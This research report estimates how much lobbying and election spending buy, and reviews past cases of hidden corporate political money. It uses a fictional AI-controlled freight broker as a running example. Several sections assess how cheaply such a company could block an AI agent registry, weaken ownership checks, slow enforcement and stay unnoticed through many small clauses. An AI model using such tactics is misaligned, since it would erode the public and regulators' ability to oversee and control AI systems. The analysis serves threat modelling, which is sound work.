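| Pellworth's aim | Chance without lobbying | Spending | Change in chance (percentage points) | Expected gain | Gain minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the supervisor bill | Certain to pass | $66,000 | −0.40 | $1.6 million | +$1.5 million |
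| Block the supervisor bill | Certain to pass | $3 million | −1.19 | $4.8 million | +$1.8 million |
| Block the supervisor bill | 10% | $66,000 | −0.04 | $160,000 | +$94,000 |
| Block the supervisor bill | 10% | $3 million | −0.12 | $480,000 | −$2.5 million |
| Pass the AI company bill | None | $66,000 | +0.017 | $68,000 | +$2,000 |
| Pass the AI company bill | None | $3 million | +0.05 | $200,000 | −$2.8 million |

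The third row is probably the most realistic, since 8.4% of Kang's energy proposals became law. Its return is 142%, close to the average for the real coalitions. At most lobbying firms' prices, $66,000 would pay for three to six months of work.

These figures assume that Pellworth is the only one lobbying on each bill, cares only about expected profit, and pays nothing to get started. They also assume that it faces the same odds as energy companies did in 2007 and 2008, at the prices of that time. The estimated effect of spending $3 million to block a bill is also very uncertain, ranging from a fall of about 2.5 points to a tiny rise.

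Newer research by Buzard, Canen and Saiegh supports the idea that the first dollars spent on lobbying bring most of the benefit. They found that the benefit of extra lobbying falls quickly and that a few firms get most of the gains, according to a summary by PoliSciData. They also found that investors expect the share prices of firms that lobby to swing less after an election, so lobbying may work partly as insurance.

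### The advantage of defending the status quo

Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending existing policy predicted lobbying success better than almost anything else they measured. A bill has to get through committees, both houses and the president, so its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. Their argument is also easier to make, because they can raise doubts about an untested policy without proposing anything themselves. They also win without any effort if Congress ignores the bill.

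A study of the 2009 climate bill similarly found that lobbying by firms that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

The size of opponents' advantage is unclear. In Kang's main model, a dollar spent against a proposal has more than 20 times the effect of a dollar spent for it, but that comparison gives each side the starting odds that suit it best. The gap may disappear with a different formula for converting spending into odds. Over 70% of the energy proposals also died before reaching the floor of either house. The bills that lobbyists claim credit for killing would often have failed anyway.

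A disaster can wipe out the defender's advantage. Two of the failed proposals in Kang's data dealt with preventing oil spills, and only their opponents had lobbied on them. Both became law in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

### Access and connections

Money can get a donor a meeting even if it doesn't change any votes. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in 191 congressional offices. A political group asked each office to meet some of the group's local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. According to a report quoted by Election Law Blog, 12.5% of the offices that expected donors offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4%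 of those that expected ordinary constituents.

Because the group chose the offices at random, the difference almost certainly comes from the word "donor". Kalla and Broockman point out in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network that these donors were not famous or especially generous. A large donor might therefore do better. But the experiment involved one group asking for one kind of meeting, and it could not show whether the meetings changed policy.

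Officials outside legislatures may not favor donors. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The law requires officials to answer such requests, whereas a legislator can turn down a meeting for any reason.

Since Pellworth can't donate to federal candidates, it would depend more on its lobbyists' connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue when the senator left office. Their knowledge of policy didn't change when the senator left, so the drop is good evidence that clients had been paying for the connection. The drop came to about $177,000 a year per lobbyist, according to LSE's *Putting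 a price on the value of Washington political connections*, and was larger if the departing member sat on a committee that controlled taxes or spending.

Expertise also has some value. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found a group of expert lobbyists whom even politicians from the other party listen to. But when politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists with ties to them tended to switch to the new subject. Connections also earned lobbyists a more consistent premium than expertise did, which is a disadvantage for a company whose main strength is producing research cheaply. However, both studies measure what clients pay, and clients may be overpaying.

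### What investors and grants suggest

Some researchers look at share prices to avoid the problem of measuring policy. *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* uses Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016, which ended American participation in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement. Companies that had lobbied for the agreement lost 1.68% of their share value relative to others. Part of that loss must reflect the agreement itself, since the companies that lobbied for it probably had the most to gain from it.

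*How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* avoids this difficulty by studying the 2007 act that tightened lobbying disclosure rules. Share prices fell more at companies that lobbied heavily relative to their size. Investors apparently thought closer scrutiny would make lobbying less valuable, which gives some hope that disclosure will restrain a company like Pellworth.

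*Firm Lobbying in the European Union* uses records of meetings with the European Commission, the EU's executive, and finds that firms that lobby receive larger grants. It tests in two ways whether lobbying causes this, and argues that it does. A grant benefits a single firm and, unlike a tax or a trade agreement, rarely provokes organised opposition, so it may be closer to the kind of favour that lobbying gets most easily.

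### What would be cheap for an AI-controlled company

Lobbying is cheapest when it seeks a narrow, technical change that attracts little notice and leaves the law mostly as it is. Broad changes that the public cares about cost far more and often fail no matter how much is spent.

Going unnoticed helps lobbyists only up to a point. Optometrists in Baumgartner's sample wanted Congress to pay for training new graduates, and their main problem was getting anyone interested. A small change usually has to be part of a larger bill to pass. In 2008, an energy bill containing a tax credit for solar power failed, but Congress then added the credit to the bank bailout bill. About a fifth of the failed bills in Kang's data contained proposals that later became law in another bill. Anyone watching for an AI-controlled company's influence would therefore have to track individual clauses as well as bills.

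Stopping a registry of AI agents, one of Pellworth's four special aims, looks cheap as long as no registry exists, because Pellworth would be defending the status quo and human-run companies that dislike paperwork would probably help. The cost would rise sharply if an AI agent caused a well-publicised disaster, as the cost of opposing the oil spill rules did.

Weakening the checks on who owns a company could also cost Pellworth little if it asked only for a higher threshold or a later start date. Few people would read such a clause, and the bill containing it would be advancing anyway. Repealing a rule already in force would be harder, because Pellworth would then be the one asking to change the law.

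Slow enforcement may be the easiest result to get through lobbying, since an agency's budget can stay small without anyone passing a law to shrink it. But none of these studies measured how much lobbying contributes to slow enforcement.

Legal standing for AI would cost the most. Pellworth would have to win at every stage, on a subject that newspapers cover and most voters have an opinion about. Kang estimates that spending $3 million in support of a proposal raised its chances of passing by at most 0.05 percentage points. Almost all of this research is about Congress, though, and a small state that earns money from registering companies might be much easier to persuade.

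An AI-controlled company might also lobby on more and smaller proposals than a human-run one. In Kang's model, a coalition must pay for initial research before it can lobby on a proposal, and this cost deters it from lobbying on many smaller ones. An AI could do most of that research for almost nothing. Because the first dollars spent on a proposal have the most effect, Pellworth would probably get more from spending $66,000 on each of 45 small clauses than from spending $3 million on one bill, provided that it could find 45 clauses worth the effort and enough lobbyists willing to promote them.

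## How much does election spending buy?

Election spending changes few votes in a general election, because most people vote for their party whatever advertisements they see. It seems to change more votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. Its largest effect may be to frighten or reward politicians who already hold office, though that effect is very hard to measure. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms and lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided.

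### Changing votes

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) is the broadest test of whether campaigns change votes. It combines 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a real campaign picks some voters at random to receive mail, a phone call or a visit, and researchers compare them with similar voters the campaign left alone. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect was about zero. The best estimate was that contact persuades one voter in 800, and the highest estimate consistent with the data was one in 175.

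In the paper's own experiments, canvassers from a national organisation talked to voters face to face. Nearly all of these experiments also found no effect on election day. The same organisation did change votes in a 2015 primary, so the lack of effect wasn't simply due to bad canvassing.

Kalla and Broockman think voters are hard to persuade by the autumn because they have already heard the arguments in the news and most of them decide by party label. Campaign contact many months before an election often shifts opinion, but the shift fades before people vote. On ballot measures, which carry no party label, contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The average in primaries was 4.5 points, but it is based on seven estimates and the margin of error includes zero. The two most precise estimates were 0.4 and 1.4 points.

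Few of these experiments tested television advertising. The best estimates of its effect compare neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets, whose residents therefore saw different numbers of advertisements. In elections from 2000 to 2018, airing 100 more advertisements than the other side raised a candidate's share of the vote by about 0.02 percentage points in a presidential race, 0.05 in a Senate race and 0.09 in a House race. For state treasurer, an office most voters know little about, the gain was about 0.35 points. Most experiments are too small to detect effects of this size, so their results don't really conflict with these estimates. At the prices of the time, a vote cost about $365 in a presidential race and $200 in a Senate race.

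Pellworth, the fictional freight broker, has spent $1 million on its own advertisements against Senator Dunmore and given $3 million to a super PAC that opposes her. If all $4 million went to television advertisements at $200 a vote, she would lose 20,000 votes to her opponent. In a state where 3 million people vote, that would shift the gap between the candidates by 1.3 points. The table shows how this would change her chances of winning, assuming that the polls come within 5 points of the true gap about two-thirds of the time.

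| Dunmore's lead in the polls | Chance she loses without the advertisements | Chance she loses with them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 61% |
| 5 points | 16% | 23% |
| 10 points | 2% | 4% |

These figures are favorable to Pellworth. Dunmore's supporters would probably buy advertisements in reply, and super PACs pay more for airtime than candidates, who have a legal right to the lowest rate. Her defeat would also remove only one supporter of the freight bill from a Senate of 100. Still, a senator in a tied race might well drop a freight bill to avoid an 11-point increase in the risk of losing the seat. An advertising campaign can therefore frighten a senator even if it changes very few votes.

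### What a win is worth to the donor

If politicians favor their donors, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it supported wins. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch describe looking for this gain in the share prices of nearly 3,000 firms, using nearly 19,000 elections over three decades. They concentrated on very close races, where luck largely determined who won. Firms whose candidate barely won did no better on the stock market than firms whose candidate barely lost.

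Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports an average gain of 0.05% of a firm's value, small enough to be due to chance. For the median firm, worth about $1 billion, that would be $500,000. But the median firm gave only $3,750 per election cycle, so even a gain too small to detect could be an excellent return. The study does rule out a gain above 0.3%, or about $3 million for the same firm.

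A smaller study reached the opposite conclusion. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, compared firms that backed winners with firms that backed losers in close special elections, and found a gap of 1.7% to 6.8% of firm value. Special elections are useful because they happen at odd times, when less other political news moves share prices. But they are rare, and a result from a few races is more likely to be a fluke, so the larger study seems more reliable.

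Both studies are about campaign contributions, mostly small ones from corporate PACs. Neither tests what a company gains by giving millions to a super PAC. Focusing on close races also leaves out the politicians who might be most useful to a donor, such as a committee chair who wins easily every time. Fowler and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by tracking betting odds in 119 Senate races, and again found no clear benefit to donors. But the odds wouldn't move much in a race the chair was expected to win easily, so this method also reveals little about the value of supporting such politicians.

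### AI that argues with voters

An AI-controlled company might also try to persuade voters through conversation, which most of the older research on campaigns doesn't cover. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This was true even when the experts chose the issue, researched it beforehand and could win a £1,000 bonus. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

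The AI's advantage came from supplying more information, faster. Coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. This advantage doesn't carry over to television advertisements, because a 30-second slot fits only a few sentences, whoever writes them.

It is hard to get voters to take part in conversations meant to persuade them. Suppose Pellworth invited all 3 million voters in Dunmore's state to chat with an AI about the election, one in 50 accepted, and one conversation in 20 changed a vote. Pellworth would gain 3,000 votes from 60,000 conversations. Gaining that many votes through television would cost $600,000, so the conversations could be a bargain if the invitations were cheap, but 3,000 votes would rarely decide a Senate race.

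Both acceptance and persuasion could easily be lower than in this example. Shifting someone's opinion on a policy is also easier than getting a partisan to vote for the other party. Judging by the field experiments, persuasive AI would help a spender most in ballot measures and primaries.

### Fairshake in 2024

The cryptocurrency industry is the best-known case of companies using election money to change policy. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent roughly $130 million on the 2024 elections, attacking candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked and supporting allies in both parties. About $10 million of this paid for attacks on Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost in California's all-party Senate primary, and about $40 million went towards defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee.

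After Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Its spending may have decided the race, but that is hard to prove. Brown lost by about 200,000 votes in a state that Donald Trump won by 11 points. At $200 a vote, $40 million would have bought about 200,000 votes, enough to change the result. But that price comes from ordinary races. Ohio voters in 2024 saw so many advertisements from both sides that each extra one probably had much less effect.

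Fairshake also claimed that 91% of its candidates had won in 2024. White calls the industry's approach "back the winners" because its super PACs spread small sums across races their candidates were going to win anyway. This rewards friendly politicians and produces a high win rate.

The endorsements of Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group with links to the crypto exchange Coinbase, show that a group can achieve such a record largely by choosing favourites. White found that 32 of the 39 candidates it endorsed in 2024 had at least a 75% chance of winning, and 27 of those had at least a 90% chance. If those 27 had a 95% chance on average, the next five 82% and the other seven 50%, about 33 of the 39 (85%) would be expected to win even if crypto money had no effect.

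The laws that followed are better evidence of influence than the win rate. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which the industry had lobbied for. It was the first federal law for stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The bill needed some Democratic support to overcome a filibuster, and eighteen Democratic senators voted for it.

Fear of Fairshake may have brought some of those votes. The industry encouraged that fear. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". But the president also wanted the bill, most Republicans supported it, and some Democrats thought stablecoins needed rules. Nobody can say how much Fairshake's spending helped the law pass without knowing how those Democrats would have voted if Fairshake had never existed.

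### Fairshake in 2026

Two years later Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to stop him, the most it had ever spent on a race, but he won. Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, an industry ally who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat despite $1.9 million in crypto support.

A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White, whose count differs slightly, found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it to back candidates who lost.

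The industry did better in primaries. Crypto super PACs put $48.5 million into competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it supported winners. In general elections that were competitive or where their candidate was the underdog, they spent $69.5 million on the losing side of seven races and $13.5 million on the winning side of one, opposing the independent Dan Osborn in Nebraska. This is roughly what we would expect from the field experiments, although the Ohio race accounts for most of the $69.5 million.

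Even some primary spending failed. Crypto groups spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she won the primary and the general election. AI and crypto groups together spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*).

Fairshake will still have influence in Congress because most of the candidates it backed will be there. But that influence had already fallen short during the midterm campaign, when the industry couldn't win enough Senate support for its biggest legislative priority, according to The American Prospect.

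### The AI super PACs in 2026

The AI industry copied Fairshake's model but split its money between two rival networks. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Shortly before it launched, the Senate had removed a provision to override state AI laws from a bill (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Public First wanted stronger safeguards.

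In the primaries, Leading the Future often supported candidates without saying much about AI. One of its affiliates spent about $372,000 on a Texas advertisement that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement did not explicitly refer to AI and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. The advertisement may have helped, but Leading the Future could also have picked him because he was likely to win.

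The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its main target. It spent about $8 million against him, while groups that favour AI regulation spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

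Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher had co-sponsored the same bill and supported a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had been the favourite and was helped by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, so neither AI network can claim to have decided the race.

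The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credited the backlash against the attacks with bringing Bores "within a few thousand votes" of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The effect of the backlash is hard to separate from that of the $19 million spent supporting Bores, which could also have made a little-known candidate popular.

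Both networks spent far less after the primaries. By late October they had spent $8.5 million on the general election, compared with $50.7 million on the primaries, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge calculated from federal filings and independent race ratings that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future could have spent more. It had $31 million in reserve in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

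Public opinion probably explains much of this retreat. Anger over data centres had grown during the year, and an advertisement from an AI group could have embarrassed the candidate it was meant to help. But a super PAC that cared only about influence might have made the same choice, because advertising changes the fewest minds in a general election. Sledge suggested another motive, that the groups backed candidates in safe seats to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", where a few allies can be enough to block a bill.

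Leading the Future spent heavily on one competitive Senate race, in South Carolina, and its candidate lost. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won, nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

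### Reconciling the figures

Press figures for the AI industry's campaign range from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly because they count different things. The largest figures are for money raised. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But OpenSecrets, a research group that tallied federal filings, put Leading the Future's total at just over $75 million in June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The group's own figure may include pledges and money held by its nonprofit, which those filings don't cover.

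The best figure for spending on congressional races is $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. It fits her other totals, since adding the crypto industry's $170 million gives about $250 million. Leading the Future and Public First had spent $59 million of the $79 million by late October. Smaller AI groups, such as Alliance for a Better Future and the Guardrails Alliance, and spending in the last days of the campaign probably account for most of the other $20 million.

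Figures for individual races differ for similar reasons. Rogelberg's total of $27 million for the New York primary includes all the groups that favour AI regulation, while Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two main networks. For South Carolina, White put spending at $4.1 million on the morning after the election and Stan put it at $4.8 million a day later, perhaps because more reports had come in.

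The $79 million doesn't include lobbying, issue advertising by nonprofits or spending on state elections, such as Leading the Future's funding of a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. It is a good measure of what AI super PACs spent on congressional elections, but is too low to cover everything the industry spent on politics.

### Did the money fail?

The midterm results are weak evidence that AI money failed. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost their close races, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. Many of the Republicans who lost would probably have lost without any AI money, just as many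 of Fairshake's winners in 2024 would have won without Fairshake.

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation also backed losing candidates. Public First, which wanted tighter rules, supported Republicans who lost. In Colorado, the side that favours regulation helped the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseat a Republican, a result that Leading the Future probably did not want. The midterms are therefore better evidence that candidates backed by AI money did not reliably win than that voters rejected one policy.

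Alternatively, the spending may have worked as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly trying to send "a signal to other politicians". In his account, Leading the Future wanted to show them that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Such a warning can work even if the target wins, because winning against $8 million of attacks is expensive and exhausting.

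So far there is little sign that the warning worked. Lasher promised to pursue AI regulation after watching what happened to Bores. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate contest in June after criticising AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. Sledge noticed that general election candidates were competing to look tougher on AI safety. If Leading the Future had frightened politicians in general, fewer of them would probably have campaigned on AI safety.

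But these are only the politicians who spoke up. A legislator who decides out of fear not to write a bill, or to let a committee weaken one, leaves no public record of the reason. Researchers could look for this by comparing what legislators sponsored before and after the super PACs arrived, particularly in districts similar to Bores', but nobody appears to have done so yet. For now, the safest conclusion is that the AI super PACs failed to make regulation too dangerous to support publicly, though they may have discouraged some legislators from pursuing it.

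### When voters care about the issue

Fairshake seems to have had more influence in 2024 than the AI super PACs had in 2026, and public attention probably explains part of the difference. Few voters choose a senator because of stablecoin rules, so a legislator could support the crypto industry without losing many votes, and the industry could attack its opponents over other issues. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* points out that the industry's advertisements generally don't try to persuade voters that crypto matters.

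AI was harder to keep out of public debate. In a March poll by NBC News, 57% of voters said its risks outweighed its benefits. AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, but it had risen in importance more than any other issue. Data centres turned a fairly abstract worry into a local one about land, water and electricity, so voters who rank AI low may still care a lot about a data centre being built nearby.

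Once voters care about an issue, a politician has to weigh the industry's money against the votes they would lose by taking its side. In the example above, $4 million of advertising shifted the gap in a Senate race by 1.3 points. An unpopular position on a proposed data centre could easily lose a candidate more than that. Opponents can also use the money against the politician by telling voters where it came from, as Andrews and Fiefia did.

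Pellworth's money would therefore have the most effect on the bill requiring freight brokers to name a human supervisor, because most voters will never hear of that bill. Its advertisements against Dunmore could be about fuel prices or crime. The same money would do much less for a bill letting AIs run companies, because opponents could explain that bill to voters in one sentence. Even the freight bill would stop being obscure if a reporter discovered that an AI made Pellworth's decisions. Dunmore could then tell voters in her own advertisements that a company run by an AI was spending millions to unseat her.

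## How have companies hidden political money before, and what exposed them?

Companies have hidden political money behind nonprofits, newly formed companies and employees who posed as the donors. The best-documented American cases came to light mainly because people talked. One man went to the FBI after a lobbyist offered him money, reporters interviewed foreign owners, and executives confessed after their company collapsed. These companies were run by humans, but their cases are the nearest guide to how an AI-controlled company might get caught. Such a company would have fewer people who could talk, though it might keep fuller records.

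### FirstEnergy and Generation Now

FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and its subsidiary secretly paid about $60 million to help the politician Larry Householder, and got a law worth $1.3 billion in return. FirstEnergy wanted the state to rescue two nuclear plants that the subsidiary was running at a loss. Householder needed money to elect candidates who would vote to make him speaker of Ohio's House of Representatives.

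In early 2017 Householder's strategist, Jeffrey Longstreth, set up a social welfare nonprofit called Generation Now, on the advice of a FirstEnergy vice president. The first $250,000 arrived in March. Generation Now paid for staff and consultants and backed candidates loyal to Householder, who became speaker in January 2019. FirstEnergy's executives then helped write the subsidy bill, House Bill 6. A lobbyist carried paper drafts between them and Householder's office about a dozen times, because neither side wanted a record of the exchange.

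Helping Householder become speaker cost FirstEnergy only about $3 million. About $15 million more went to advertisements while the bill was in the legislature, and about $38 million went to stopping a referendum that could have repealed the law. Opponents of the law failed to collect enough signatures.

The payments stayed secret for more than three years, until the FBI arrested Householder in July 2020. Undercover agents had posed as hotel developers and become clients of Neil Clark, a lobbyist close to Householder (WOSU, 2023). Clark's recorded statements fill much of the 80-page affidavit behind the charges. During the referendum fight, Matt Borges, a lobbyist for FirstEnergy's subsidiary, offered money to Tyler Fehrman, a consultant on the other side, for inside information about the signatures. Fehrman went to the FBI and helped it record later conversations. Prosecutors showed the jury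 a $15,000 check from Borges to Fehrman, which Borges' lawyers called payment for unrelated work (WYSU, 2023).

Investigators also had a "combination of phone records, bank records, and text messages", according to the criminal complaint quoted in E&E News' *Bribes, planes, power. Inside a scheme to keep coal alive*. They needed more than bank records because a company may legally give to a group like Generation Now, and the gifts were bribes only if Householder had agreed to act in return. Some of the best evidence of such an agreement came from Juan Cespedes, a lobbyist who pleaded guilty. He testified that a colleague had handed Householder a $400,000 check during a talk about the bailout in order to tie the money to the legislation.

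FirstEnergy admitted the bribery in 2021 and paid $230 million to have the federal charges dropped. Consultants had told the company it could face nearly $4 billion in fines if indicted, according to Loveland Magazine. A jury convicted Householder and Borges in 2023, and Householder is serving a 20-year sentence. The Supreme Court refused to hear their appeals in April 2026, and Householder's lawyer said he would resume seeking a presidential pardon (Associated Press, *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker’s and lobbyist’s convictions*, 2026).

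After P.G. Sittenfeld, a former Cincinnati councilman, received a pardon in a separate corruption case, a court dismissed his indictment and ordered his fine repaid, Jordan (2026) reported in August in *Court dismisses P.G. Sittenfeld indictment, orders fine he paid be reimbursed*.

The case against FirstEnergy's own executives has gone more slowly. In March 2026, a jury deadlocked in the trial of former chief executive Chuck Jones and former senior vice president Michael Dowling (Brown 2026, *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial*). In June, a grand jury indicted them again (Brown 2026), alleging that they had bribed a utility regulator (Law360, *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial*).

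Much of House Bill 6 stayed in force after the scandal. Legislators revoked the nuclear subsidy in 2021, but the law still cost electricity customers about half a billion dollars, according to Kowalski's *Supreme Court won't hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*. It also greatly weakened Ohio's clean energy standards and subsidised two coal plants from the 1950s. The coal subsidy, which legislators ended only in 2025, mainly benefited other utilities, according to the Energy and Policy Institute. Companies that had paid no bribes therefore had a reason to defend part of the law.

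### FTX and its straw donors

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave money to politicians in its executives' names. Federal prosecutors said that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, used customers' deposits to make more than $100 million in political contributions before the 2022 midterms. They said he wanted better standing in Washington and laws that suited FTX.

Bankman-Fried gave some of this money openly under his own name. Two executives acted as straw donors for other gifts. Nishad Singh gave mostly to left-leaning candidates, and Ryan Salame gave to Republicans. The money went from Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading firm, to the executives' bank accounts and then to campaigns. Prosecutors counted more than 300 illegal contributions made through straw donors or with corporate funds.

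The recipients' filings listed many of these gifts under the wrong donor's name. The scheme lasted about a year. In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's weak finances, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy three days after the election. New managers took over the company's records. The group had discussed donations in a chat that automatically deleted its messages, but records of the bank transfers remained. Singh and Salame later pleaded guilty.

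FTX supported a Senate bill that would have given the Commodity Futures Trading Commission more power over crypto trading, but the bill died after the company collapsed. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence. Prosecutors dropped the separate campaign finance charge because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him on it. An appeals court heard his case in November 2025, and President Trump said in January 2026 that he did not plan to pardon him.

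### Global Energy Producers

Lev Parnas and Igor Fruman, two Florida businessmen, formed Global Energy Producers in Delaware in April 2018. The next month, America First Action, a super PAC supporting Trump, received $325,000 in the company's name. According to their indictment, the company had no income or significant assets, and the money came from a loan to Fruman. They wanted access to politicians and publicity for a planned natural gas business. They got access, including a small dinner for donors that Trump attended, but the gas business came to nothing.

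The first clue was the super PAC's routine report, which listed a donor company with no visible business. Delaware's records showed that the company was only about a month old when it gave. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in July, about two months after the gift. Parnas replied with a sworn statement that the company was genuine.

The true source came out almost a year later in an unrelated lawsuit, in which a family trust was trying to collect a debt from Parnas. Bank records from that case showed that another of his companies had wired the $325,000. Federal agents arrested both men in October 2019. A jury convicted Parnas in 2021 on charges that included lying to the FEC, and a judge sentenced him the next year to 20 months in prison. Fruman received a year and a day after admitting he had solicited foreign money for other contributions.

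### Two companies with foreign owners

Wheatland Tube and American Pacific International Capital gave under their own names, so anyone could look up their gifts. They hid that foreign owners had taken part in the decision to give, and the owners' involvement made the gifts illegal.

Wheatland Tube, an American maker of steel pipe, gave America First Action $1.75 million in 2018. Barry Zekelman, a Canadian, controlled its parent company and wanted protection from imported steel. He attended the same dinner as Parnas and Fruman, and a recording captured him raising steel imports and the rules on truck drivers' hours with Trump. Trump had imposed the steel tariffs shortly before the first gift, so the money cannot have bought those, but it may have helped Zekelman argue for more. The New York Times interviewed him and questioned his role in May 2019, 13 months after the first gift. The FEC later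 found that he had taken part in the decision to give, and the companies agreed to pay $975,000.

American Pacific, the California company that the FEC fined $550,000, gave $1.3 million in 2015 to Right to Rise, a super PAC supporting Jeb Bush for president. Bush's brother Neil sat on the company's board. The company's Chinese owners got no visible benefit, because Bush dropped out in February 2016. The Intercept revealed the owners' role that August, using an interview with one of them, Gordon Tang, and a memo by the super PAC's lawyer. Right to Rise paid a separate fine of $390,000.

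The two companies' fines equaled half of what they had given, and each came roughly three years after the press reports. A company that cared only about money might treat a fine of that size as an added cost of donating.

| Case | Amount | Aim | Gain | Time hidden | What broke it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | About $60 million | Rescue of two nuclear plants | A $1.3 billion law | 3 years 4 months | An informant, undercover agents and recordings | Weaker clean energy standards; a coal subsidy until 2025 |
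| FTX | Over $100 million, partly given openly | Friendly crypto laws | Access, but no law | About a year | Bankruptcy, then guilty pleas | No known policy gain |
| Global Energy Producers | $325,000 | Access and publicity | A dinner with the president | 2 months to the first complaint, 13 to the true source | A routine filing, then a creditor's lawsuit | No known policy gain |
| Wheatland Tube | $1.75 million | Limits on steel imports | Access | 13 months | A newspaper | Tariffs that predated the gifts |
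| American Pacific | $1.3 million | Probably access | Nothing visible | 17 months | Journalists | No known policy gain |

In all five cases, the public learned who was really behind the money only after the election was over or the law had passed.

### Leading the Future's payments

A 2026 dispute concerns the recipients of political money rather than the donors. American Mission and Think Big, the super PACs affiliated with Leading the Future, have paid most of their money to two new Delaware companies. Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleges in an FEC complaint that these companies conceal which businesses made the advertisements, ran the polls and gave the advice.

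American Mission pays Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big pays Lantern Production Consultants. Summit Ridge and Lantern were both formed on 30 October 2025 and use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either, and no other clients except a Florida political committee that Leading the Future funds. When it complained in May, the two companies had received over $10.5 million. By late October, American Mission had reported paying Summit Ridge $17.4 million, and Think Big had reported paying Lantern $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Intercept.

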